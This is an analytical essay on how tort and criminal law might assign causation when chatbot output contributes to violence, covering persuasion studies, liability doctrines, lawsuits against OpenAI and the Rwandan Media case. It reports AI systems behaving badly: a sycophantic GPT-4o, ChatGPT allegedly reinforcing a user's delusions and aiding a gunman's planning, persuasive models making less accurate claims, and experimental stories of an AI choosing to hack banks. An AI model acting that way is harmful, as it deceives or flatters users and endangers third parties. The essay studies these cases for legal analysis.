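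In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, a summary of his own critical article, Gordon Danning objects that reception is a poor measure of who listened. Rwandans often gathered to listen where the signal was good, and many farmed on slopes with better reception than the valleys below. Danning also found that adding reception to a statistical model barely improved its predictions of which areas had more violence.

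The first objection is serious, although random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the estimated effect too small. The prediction test seems weaker, because a real cause can be too small to be much use for prediction. A typical difference in coverage (one standard deviation) changed participation by only 12–13%, so other differences between villages could easily outweigh it in a forecast.

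Interviews with perpetrators give a rough check on the total. The political scientist Scott Straus argued that claims of direct and massive media effects in Rwanda conflict with decades of research on political communication. In his 2007 study, only 15% of perpetrators named radio as a key influence on their decision, according to The EastAfrican's *The media’s role in Genocide Against Tutsi is still contested*. People are unreliable judges of what influenced them, and someone recruited by a listener might never mention the radio. Still, 15% and 10% are both far lower than the popular view that radio drove the country to murder would suggest.

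### Facebook and attacks on refugees

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied a case closer to the slanted posts. They collected more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and early 2017, and counted the posts about refugees that appeared each week on the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a right-wing party. They then asked whether attacks rose in weeks with many such posts, and whether they rose more in municipalities where more people used Facebook.

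It was larger, but that alone doesn't show that the posts caused the attacks. A crime reported on television could provoke both the posts and the attacks, and places with many AfD supporters on Facebook might react more strongly to any news about refugees. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at internet and Facebook outages. If the news itself drove the attacks, a local outage should make little difference. They found that the link between online hostility and attacks largely disappeared where and when people were cut off.

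Critics focused on how the study measured Facebook use. The company doesn't publish figures for each town, so the researchers counted followers of the AfD's page and, as a measure of ordinary use, people who interacted with the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread. Both groups are small and may differ from other users. The New York Times reported in 2018, from an early version of the study, that attacks were about 50% higher where Facebook use was well above average. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook had caused a 50% increase in attacks, which the published design can't show because it compares changes over time within each municipality and leaves out any steady difference between places with high and low use.

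The outage evidence makes it more likely that social media spread some of the violence, but it doesn't show which attacks would not have happened without it. Because the evidence covers social media as a whole, a court would need a further estimate to isolate the effect of one page, let alone one author or AI system.

### What AI persuasion experiments measure

Chatbot experiments have a major advantage over the radio and Facebook studies because researchers can randomly assign who talks to the chatbot. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest set of these experiments in *Science* in December 2025, with nearly 77,000 British participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect on opinion by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive setup moved opinion by about 16 points on a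 100-point scale. The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same month that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points.

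These results help establish general causation because they show that conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. The finding about training and instructions is also relevant to design, because the developer or deployer chooses both. But changing someone's opinion about migrants is very different from causing an assault. Participants also agreed to take part, were paid for their attention, and mostly answered questions straight afterwards. The experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* are more relevant because they also recorded behaviour, but the choices concerned matters such as money and health.

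No experiment could ethically test whether a chatbot provokes violence, and one would need an impractical number of participants anyway. If one person in 100,000 commits a violent assault in a year, a year-long trial of 77,000 people would have fewer than one assault on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% increase, researchers would need about 20 million people in each group.

A small average change in opinion can matter more than it seems. If hostility follows a bell curve and only people more than 4 standard deviations above the average turn violent, a chatbot that moves everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation increases the number of violent people by about 50%. But the people at the extreme might already be as hostile as they will get, or might ignore a chatbot, in which case the same average shift would cause no violence. The experiments include too few such people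 to show which possibility is correct.

Natural experiments seem more promising. A researcher could compare places before, during and after a chatbot outage, as Müller and Schwarz did with Facebook. Updates would be even better, because they change the model's behaviour without changing access to it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have been hard to study this way, since OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. If a developer released an update to randomly chosen regions first and recorded which ones, researchers could make the same kind of comparison that the Rwandan hills allowed by accident.

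### Sharing liability by market share

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules when claimants could prove that an industry had harmed them but not which company. The leading case is California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed as an adult. About 200 companies had sold DES, many using the same formula, and by then nobody could say which company had made the pills her mother took.

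The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. Over many cases, a company with 10% of the market should pay for about as many injuries as it caused, even if some of the people it pays were injured by another company's pills.

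Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, proposes dividing liability by market share when a person cannot tell which company's AI caused an injury. A few very large companies dominate the industry, and Lior thinks their systems are similar enough for this approach. Some harms may also take years to appear, as they did with the drug DES. The threat of paying a share might encourage companies to keep better records of what they release. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to extend the approach beyond DES, partly because they look for interchangeable products.

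That requirement is a bigger obstacle than Lior acknowledges. DES pills made to the same formula carried the same risk, but two versions of GPT-4o released weeks apart behaved so differently that OpenAI withdrew the later one. Suppose developer A's chatbot writes 60% of all AI-written posts about migrants and 1% of them are slanted, while developer B's writes the other 40% and 3% are slanted. Out of every 1,000 posts, A's chatbot writes 6 slanted ones and B's writes 12. A court that used market share would charge A 60% of the damages, although its chatbot wrote only a third of the slanted posts.

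Sindell knew that her mother had taken DES, but not which company had made it. A person assaulted in an exposed town doesn't know whether any chatbot's post played a part, and market share can't establish that. Market-share liability would better suit the worker in the rumour example, if other evidence showed that some AI system wrote the post and the log was gone.

### Liability for increasing a risk

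English courts have gone further for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had each wrongly exposed workers to asbestos, and no one could prove scientifically whose fibres had started the disease. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make each employer liable. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it held that each employer was liable only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can again recover full damages from one employer.

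In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held an employer fully liable even though its asbestos had raised the risk to only about 1.18 times the background level, according to Luo and colleagues. That makes the excess fraction about 15%. The court rejected the employer's argument that the claimant had to show that the risk had doubled.

The slanted posts would probably not qualify for the *Fairchild* exception. English judges have treated it as an exception for cases where science cannot identify the source and the possible sources work in much the same way. In the earlier case of *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby's blindness had five quite different possible causes. The House of Lords refused to infer that the hospital's mistake was responsible merely because it had added to the risk. An assault on a migrant to which alcohol, local politics and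 a personal grudge may all have contributed looks much more like *Wilsher*.

The approach in *Barker* would nevertheless match the developer's total damages to the harm it caused if legislators extended it. Suppose each of the 1,000 assaults warrants $100,000 in damages. Paying every victim 23.1% of that would cost the developer $23.1 million, the same as full payment for 231 assaults. Under a doubling rule, the developer would pay nothing. If the relative risk were 2.1, it would pay $100 million under that rule for about $52 million of harm.

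Greenland and Robins describe a proposal of this kind from the 1980s, by the US senator Orrin Hatch, to compensate people who developed cancer after exposure to radiation. Proportional payment gives the developer a sensible reason to reduce the risk, but it pays each person the wrong amount. The 231 people whom the posts harmed would receive less than a quarter of their loss, and the other 769 would receive money for an injury the developer didn't cause. A civil penalty paid to the state avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on identifying victims. Any error in the estimated excess also makes the proportional payment wrong. If confounding had inflated the excess from 100 to 231, the developer would pay more than twice what it owed.

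### The comparison with climate claims

Climate litigation raises a similar problem with much better measurements. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide from Huaraz in Peru, sued the German energy company RWE because a melting glacier threatened to flood his house. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of the protection he needed, about €17,000, because researchers had estimated that RWE was responsible for that share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions.

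The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025, nearly ten years after it was filed. The court accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable under German property law for a share of the cost of protecting property, even on the other side of the world. The claim failed because experts put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1%, which the court considered too low, and not because RWE's share of emissions was tiny.

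In April 2025, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin published a method in *Nature* for estimating the economic losses caused by a company's emissions. They ran a climate model with all historical emissions and again without one company's, much as an engineer retrains an AI model without one example. They used the temperature difference to calculate the change in extreme heat in each region, then estimated the lost income from past data on heat and economic growth. They estimated that extreme heat due to Chevron's emissions caused losses of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion between 1991 and 2020. The wide range shows how much uncertainty the later steps add, even when a company's emissions are well documented.

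A developer's equivalent share would have to combine, for each source of slanted posts, the number of posts (N), the average audience per post (A), and the average increase in the chance of an assault each time someone sees a post (E).

share = (N × A × E for one developer) / (total of N × A × E for all sources)

The developer could count its slanted outputs if it kept the logs, and platforms know how many people saw a post. But the chatbot's share has to be measured against posts from all sources, including human writers, just as RWE's share was measured against everyone's industrial emissions. If hostile posts from all sources caused 23% of assaults, and one chatbot wrote 2% of the hostile posts people saw, and its posts were as provocative as the rest, they would account for about 0.46% of assaults. That is almost exactly RWE's share, and far too small to support any individual claim under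 a doubling rule.

The formula also assumes that effects add up. This is roughly true of carbon dioxide, which mixes into the atmosphere, so a tonne causes about the same warming whoever emits it. A post has no standard effect. It might do nothing in one town but, in another, bring out the last few people a crowd needs before it turns violent. Researchers have measured how far chatbots shift people's answers on opinion scales, but nobody has measured E for violence. Until someone does, a share based on the number of posts or users would reflect a developer's size more than the harm it caused.

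## When another person chooses the harmful act

Someone in the crowd outside the hostel chose to attack a worker. The worker may be able to prove that the attack would not have happened without the chatbot's post, but the developer can reply that the attacker's choice ended everyone else's responsibility. Lawyers call another person's later act an intervening act, and a "superseding" one if it relieves the earlier actor of responsibility. Courts decide whether an act is superseding as part of proximate cause.

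### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

The usual test is whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) describes a claim that failed this test. In 1989 a pump caught fire at a Texaco plant in Texas. After workers put the fire out, an employee went to help with a faulty valve, took a shortcut across a pipe rack that was still wet, and slipped. The fire was a but-for cause of her fall, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the pump was too remotely connected with her fall. The court reasoned that the pump maker's responsibility could end when the emergency ended, or when she left the usual safe path.

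The Restatement (Third) instead uses a scope-of-risk test, which limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In a standard example, which Abrams repeats, someone carelessly hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks another person's toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot somebody, so that carelessness does not create liability for the broken toe.

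To apply this test to the hostel post, a court would first decide why the developer's conduct was careless. Suppose the reason is that the chatbot turns unchecked accusations into convincing news, which may provoke readers to attack the people accused. The worker's injury is then the kind of harm a careful developer would have tried to prevent. If a driver hit a cyclist while reading the post on his phone, that injury might also not have happened without the post, but it would fall outside that risk because any other text could have distracted the driver.

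The developer would probably describe the risk more narrowly, as a risk that readers would believe something false. Under that description, the assault is outside the scope of liability.

### When a crime breaks the chain

Older decisions often treated a deliberate crime as ending the liability of whoever had created the danger. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a derailed tank car leaked petrol into a street and a man struck a match. Witnesses disagreed about whether he was lighting a cigar or starting a fire on purpose. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if the man had been careless, but not if he had acted maliciously. Hart and Honoré defended a similar distinction in *Causation in the Law*, arguing that a free, deliberate and informed act meant to cause the harm normally breaks the chain of causation.

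Modern courts make a large exception. If the defendant's conduct was careless because of the danger of a crime, the crime doesn't excuse it. A landlord who leaves the front door unlocked after a series of robberies can't escape liability by blaming the next robber, because the risk of another robbery was the reason to lock the door.

The California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a broadcast in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience ran a contest in which a disc jockey drove around the city and the first listener to find him won a cash prize. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced Ronald Weirum's car off the road, killing him. The court upheld a verdict against the station. It held that the jury could find reckless driving foreseeable when a station urges young listeners to race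 one another, and that the drivers' own misconduct did not relieve the station of liability.

Abrams discusses a more recent software case. Snapchat's "Speed Filter" let users put their current speed on a photo. In 2015 a driver using it hit Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles an hour, after apparently telling her passengers that she wanted to reach 100 and post it. The trial court dismissed Maynard's claim against Snapchat because the driver had broken the law, violated the app's terms and ignored a warning not to use it while driving. The Georgia Supreme Court disagreed in 2022 and sent the case back, reasoning that a jury could hold Snapchat responsible despite the crime if a careful manufacturer would have foreseen the risk. One judge dissented, arguing that the court had to give some weight to the criminal nature of the driving.

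The worker at the hostel could cite both cases, but neither driver in them meant to hurt anyone. The radio contest and the filter also encouraged the specific behaviour that caused the crashes, whereas the hostel post reported a rumour and contained no request for anyone to come. If the user had asked for a post that would "get people down there tonight" and the chatbot had supplied one, the comparison with *Weirum* would be much closer.

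### When there is a duty to warn

The court in *Weirum* also distinguished between making someone's position worse and failing to help them. People generally owe a duty of care when their own conduct creates a risk, but they generally have no duty to protect one person from another unless they have a special relationship with either, such as a jailer has with a prisoner.

The leading case on warnings is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him after he appeared rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

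The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim or telling the police. The duty arose from the therapist's relationship with the patient. The campus police had no such relationship with the patient or the victim, so they had no duty to warn the victim.

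California has since limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn when the threat identified no particular victim. Under a later statute, therapists can be liable for failing to protect someone only if a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the court confirmed that foreseeability alone does not create a duty to protect someone from a third party.

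It is unsettled whether an AI company has a special relationship with its users. Like a therapist, the company may receive confessions that nobody else hears, and it can end the conversation or close the account. But a therapist knows each patient and has professional training in judging them. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a killing. A screening system that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be planning a killing, so reporting every flagged user would expose thousands of harmless people to the police.

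The therapists in *Tarasoff* similarly objected that nobody can reliably predict violence. The court answered that therapists need only use reasonable skill, and that these therapists had predicted the violence. A company's position is therefore much weaker once its own staff have read a conversation and judged it dangerous.

### *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*

The developer is also several transactions away from the attacker, and gun makers have emphasized a similar distance. In 2021 Mexico's government sued seven American gun manufacturers and a wholesaler over cartel violence. The manufacturers sell mainly to wholesalers, who sell to dealers. Some dealers sell to people buying on behalf of traffickers, who smuggle the guns to the cartels. Mexico sought to recover what the cartels' violence costs the state.

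A 2005 US statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most civil suits against gun companies over crimes that other people commit with their products. One exception allows suits against a company that knowingly violated a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm. Mexico relied on this exception when it sued gun manufacturers, alleging that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. In 2024, a federal appeals court let the suit continue.

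The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 5 June 2025. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting, which requires a defendant to take part in a crime and want it to succeed. Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were breaking the law and kept supplying them, but it did not identify particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had helped with. The Court treated their alleged failure to police the dealers as indifference rather than assistance. It also noted that the designs Mexico said attracted cartels, including guns with Spanish names, appeal to lawful buyers too.

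The Court had also agreed to consider whether the chain was too long for proximate cause, but it did not decide that question. It therefore did not rule on the appeals court's view that the harm was foreseeable enough for the suit to proceed. Justice Clarence Thomas noted separately that the Court had left open what a plaintiff must show to prove a "violation" under the exception.

The decision therefore does not establish that a chain of six steps is too long. AI developers have no equivalent of the 2005 statute, and a negligence claim does not require proof that the developer wanted anyone to commit a crime. The opinion would be more useful to a developer accused of aiding and abetting, because knowing that some users are violent does not amount to trying to help them.

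### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Phoenix Ikner, a student charged with the murders, has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). State authorities say ChatGPT also gave him information about guns and ammunition and about what would attract media attention. Reese Gourley, a survivor, also sued OpenAI in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

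Joshi says that ChatGPT advised the gunman and that OpenAI should have built a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. Whether she needs to show a special relationship of the kind in *Tarasoff* could depend on whether a claim is about what OpenAI's product did, like the first, or about what the company failed to do, like the second.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing, partly by arguing that the answers were available elsewhere. In September it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion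 by early December 2026.

The argument about knowledge is strong if the gunman asked scattered questions that students and gun owners might ask for ordinary reasons, but weaker if one conversation combined them in a way that revealed the plan. Even if no employee read the messages, Joshi can argue that a carefully designed system would have recognised the pattern and stopped answering.

In May 2025, Florida judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss a negligence claim against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user who died by suicide. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she ruled the mother had properly alleged a duty to take safety precautions. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Joshi would have to extend that duty to a stranger attacked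 by a user.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their Connecticut home in August 2025, and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Two lawsuits allege that the chatbot reinforced his delusions, including the belief that his mother was trying to kill him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court over both deaths.

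OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case or pause it until the state case ended. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He decided only that the two cases could run at the same time and made no finding that ChatGPT caused either death.

His reasons still bear on causation. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his view that whether the chatbot caused Adams's death by encouraging violence to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging self-harm. He applied the same reasoning to the alleged failure to warn, because OpenAI might have known of only one of the two risks. A jury could therefore find one death foreseeable and not the other, even though both followed the same months of conversation.

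Soelberg's state of mind also matters to whether the killing was a superseding cause. Hart and Honoré's rule covers informed choices, and a man who wrongly believes his mother is about to kill him is misinformed. If ChatGPT supplied or strengthened that belief, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that he decided independently of the chatbot. But he was apparently already prone to such beliefs, as Lyons's complaint concedes, so both estates will still have to prove what the chatbot added.

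### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Thirty people who were at the school that day sued OpenAI on 2 September, when seven lawsuits by victims' families were already pending in federal court in California (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

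OpenAI has admitted that it found the shooter's use of ChatGPT concerning enough to ban her account before the attack. She then opened a second one. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew she was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). They also accuse executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued over the failure to notify authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

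The ban makes this a better case for a duty to warn than Joshi's, because OpenAI had singled out this user before anyone died. But a company may close an account for breaking its rules without believing that violence is imminent. What its staff read and what they concluded from it will probably matter more than the ban.

Even if OpenAI should have contacted the police, the plaintiffs must show that a report would have prevented the shooting. That depends on when the police would have received it, whether they would have taken it seriously, and what they could lawfully have done. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the suits so that plaintiffs can bring them in British Columbia. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that much of the evidence on causation, including testimony from police officers, mental-health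 providers and school officials, is in the province, beyond the reach of a California subpoena. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes OpenAI's argument in a filing that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's.

The California court does not appear to have ruled on these motions by early December 2026. A ruling for OpenAI would decide where the cases belong but not whether the company is liable. Canadian courts also require foreseeability. In *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers stole an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it, badly injuring one of them. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the evidence made theft foreseeable, but not injury from a thief's dangerous driving, so the garage owed the injured boy no duty. OpenAI could argue that, similarly, a disturbing conversation does not by itself make a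 school shooting foreseeable. The plaintiffs would answer that the content of the conversations provided what *Rankin* lacked, evidence that injury was foreseeable.

### Should the nearest wrongdoer absorb responsibility?

The developer's best theoretical defence in such cases comes from Abrams, who thinks courts should trace an injury's causes backwards, starting with the closest and continuing to more remote ones only if they have a reason to. They stop once the closer causes are enough to "absorb" responsibility. Abrams treats proximate cause as a comparison between two causes of the same harm. If one person leaves a knife on a desk and another uses it to stab someone, the first person's influence runs through the second, so the stabber is the more proximate cause.

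In the rumour example, a court would start with the attacker. It would need a reason to consider the user who requested the post as well, and a further reason to consider the chatbot's developer. Under this approach, companies would not be liable for every crime in which their products played some part, and judges would not have to guess how much a company could have foreseen.

The approach seems least satisfactory when the nearest wrongdoer cannot pay. The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18 and is dead, so a judgment against her estate would probably be worth little to the families. Abrams's account may let them seek redress further up the chain, because the tracing ends only when the plaintiff has full redress. But if courts continued up the chain whenever an attacker had no money, a developer's liability would depend on the attacker's wealth as well as the developer's own conduct.

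Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the developer's conduct instead. He defends negligence as the main form of liability for harm from general-purpose AI models, because judges can apply it to a chatbot, a stolen model or an agent that the company uses internally. Negligence also lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than its developer and users. He worries that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful abilities, because they would have to pay for misuse without receiving most of those benefits.

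He defends negligence law but thinks it needs changes. Suppose a chatbot validates a psychotic user's baseless belief that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and he kills her. Ramakrishnan would let the victim's family take the question of carelessness to a jury with the chatbot's behaviour as their only evidence. He compares this to the existing rule that an obvious malfunction can itself be evidence of a defective product. He would also widen the duty to avoid causing emotional injury, which negligence law recognises only in narrow circumstances. That could help people who witnessed an attack but were not physically harmed, although he proposes it only where a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer or clearly violates safety expectations.

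These proposals address duty and carelessness, but the family must still prove causation. A court could therefore accept Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule and still dismiss the case because it considers the killer solely responsible. The two positions disagree about whether the court should do so. If the developer's carelessness was its failure to guard against a user's violence, the scope-of-risk test supports letting a jury decide. That seems the better approach, since a duty to guard against violence would mean little if every violent act ended the developer's responsibility. This argument is weaker when the chatbot answered ordinary questions and the developer had no particular reason to expect a crime.

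Ramakrishnan also identifies a drawback of liability that Tumbler Ridge illustrates. Developers are often the only people who can discover new risks, but the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from looking and from disclosing what they find. A company that reviews dangerous conversations creates evidence that it knew about them. A rule based on what the company should have known reduces the advantage of not looking, but what employees wrote in a report is usually easier to prove than what they would have written if they had looked. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence law is not enough on its own and that government or independent experts must check developers' safety work in advance.

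### How lay people assign causation

American judges usually leave proximate cause to the jury unless they think reasonable people could reach only one answer. Jurors' intuitions about who caused a harm may therefore affect whether a developer pays damages. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments on such intuitions with participants from Britain and the United States, 50 in the first experiment and about 160 in each of the others.

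Participants read a short story in which someone hacks bank accounts and people lose money. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the result. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. Each party had a separate scale, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100. The researchers then changed who set the goal and who chose the method.

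| Story | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

When the user ordered the crime, participants rated the user above the AI, even though the AI was closer to the loss. A rough version of Abrams's theory might instead predict that they would choose the nearest wrongdoer. Participants also rated the human higher when the AI gave the order and a person carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to refuse than a human.

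The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. The developer had learned from safety tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the user and developer similar causal ratings. They blamed the user more, but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. In the other version, the user asked only for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer and the AI, which had carried out the hacking, similar causal ratings.

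Mentioning the developer also lowered the user's ratings, especially when the user had asked only for money, while the AI's hardly changed. The user's ratings fell similarly in the fifth experiment, which described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. A user who had asked only for money received an average causal rating of 25, compared with 51 when the AI was described as a single system. If jurors respond similarly, a plaintiff's lawyer could shift responsibility away from an innocent-looking user by explaining the technology in more detail.

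The experiments apply better to an AI agent that commits a crime than to the pending lawsuits, in which a person carried out the violence. The stories in the last two rows of the table are closer to those lawsuits, and participants rated the human far above the AI in both. Neither story mentioned a developer, so they don't show how participants would have divided responsibility between a gunman and OpenAI. Jurors would also hear days of evidence, receive legal instructions and discuss the case with one another, so a jury that has heard a family describe a death might judge quite differently from someone deciding alone about a bank theft.

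## Incitement law: words that move others to violence

To win damages, the hostel worker must show an injury and trace it back through the post. A prosecutor may not have to do either, because some speech crimes are complete as soon as the speaker speaks. The prosecutor must instead prove what the speaker intended, which is difficult with a person and harder when a language model wrote the words.

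### Incitement and instigation

In 2007, appeal judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), the UN court that tried leaders of the 1994 genocide, explained the difference between two ways of holding a speaker responsible. They did so in *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*, usually called the Media case.

Instigation means prompting another person to commit a crime. It makes the speaker responsible for that person's crime, so the crime must have happened and the prompting must have contributed substantially to it. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the crime would not have happened without the prompting. The speaker must also have intended the crime or been aware of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit it.

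Direct and public incitement to commit genocide is a crime as soon as the speaker utters or publishes the words, even if nobody acts on them. During the drafting of the 1948 Genocide Convention, the United States proposed removing incitement from the list of crimes. Other delegations defeated the proposal by 27 votes to 16, many of them arguing that the treaty had to stop such appeals before killing began. But they also rejected Soviet proposals to outlaw racist propaganda in general. The speaker must therefore intend genocide and call for it directly, and a vague suggestion is not enough.

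A call for genocide can be implicit and still count as direct. Judges consider how the intended audience would have understood the words, and acquit if the meaning remains ambiguous even in context. They must also identify the particular broadcasts or articles that amounted to incitement, and cannot convict someone for a station's "programming" as a whole. A prosecution based on a year of slightly slanted posts about migrants would fail for that reason alone, and the posts would also contain no call for genocide.

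### The Rwandan Media case

Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer, helped found the radio station RTLM, whose share of the violence Yanagizawa-Drott later estimated. Barayagwiza also led the CDR, an extremist party whose militia killed Tutsi at roadblocks. Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In December 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide, incitement, conspiracy and crimes against humanity. The presiding judge, Navanethem Pillay, said Nahimana had caused thousands of deaths "without a firearm" (JusticeInfo's *UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses* (2007)).

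Much of the appeal depended on whether RTLM's broadcasts came before or after 6 April 1994, when attackers shot down the Rwandan president's plane and the genocide began. The trial judges had found that the station named Tutsi who were later killed. The appeal judges re-examined four such cases from before that date and set two aside because the evidence of the killings themselves was too weak.

That left two men, Charles Shamukiga and Daniel Kabaka. The station had named Shamukiga since December 1993, and soldiers killed him on 7 April. It began naming Kabaka in March, and gendarmes killed him a few days into the genocide. The judges called the link between the broadcasts and the killings "tenuous". They reasoned that the longer the gap between a broadcast and a killing, the greater the chance that something else was the real cause. There was also no evidence that the killers had heard the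 station name either man.

The judges accepted that RTLM's broadcasts in the weeks after 6 April contributed to killings. RTLM broadcast the licence number of a car and said it was carrying rebels, and people at a roadblock killed Désiré Nsunguyinka and three relatives who were in it. On 11 April the station told Tutsi who had fled their homes to return, and attackers killed several who did so that day. The judges also accepted the link for a priest who died 11 days after the station had named him, so the death did not have to follow the broadcast closely. However, Nahimana didn't dispute that the later broadcasts had contributed to killings, and Barayagwiza denied it without giving reasons.

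The judges also asked whether any of 11 broadcasts from January to early April was incitement, a crime that required no proof of a killing. They found that the station had stirred up ethnic hatred but were not sure that it had called for genocide. On 16 March, for instance, a presenter reported that listeners were ready to take up "spears, bows" against the *Inkotanyi*. RTLM sometimes used that word for all Tutsi, but it also meant the rebel army, so the presenter might have meant only the rebels. The 4 June broadcast left no such doubt, because the presenter said that the *Inkotanyi* should be exterminated for belonging to "one ethnic group".

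The case of the newspaper *Kangura* shows most clearly how instigation and incitement differ. The judges thought there was "probably a link" between the paper and the genocide, through the climate of violence it helped create, but found too little evidence that its 1994 issues had contributed substantially to the killings. They therefore reversed Ngeze's conviction for instigating genocide through the paper. They upheld his conviction for incitement, partly because of a January 1994 article warning that not "a single accomplice" would be left in Rwanda if the rebels attacked again. The warning counted as a direct call to violence even though it was conditional.

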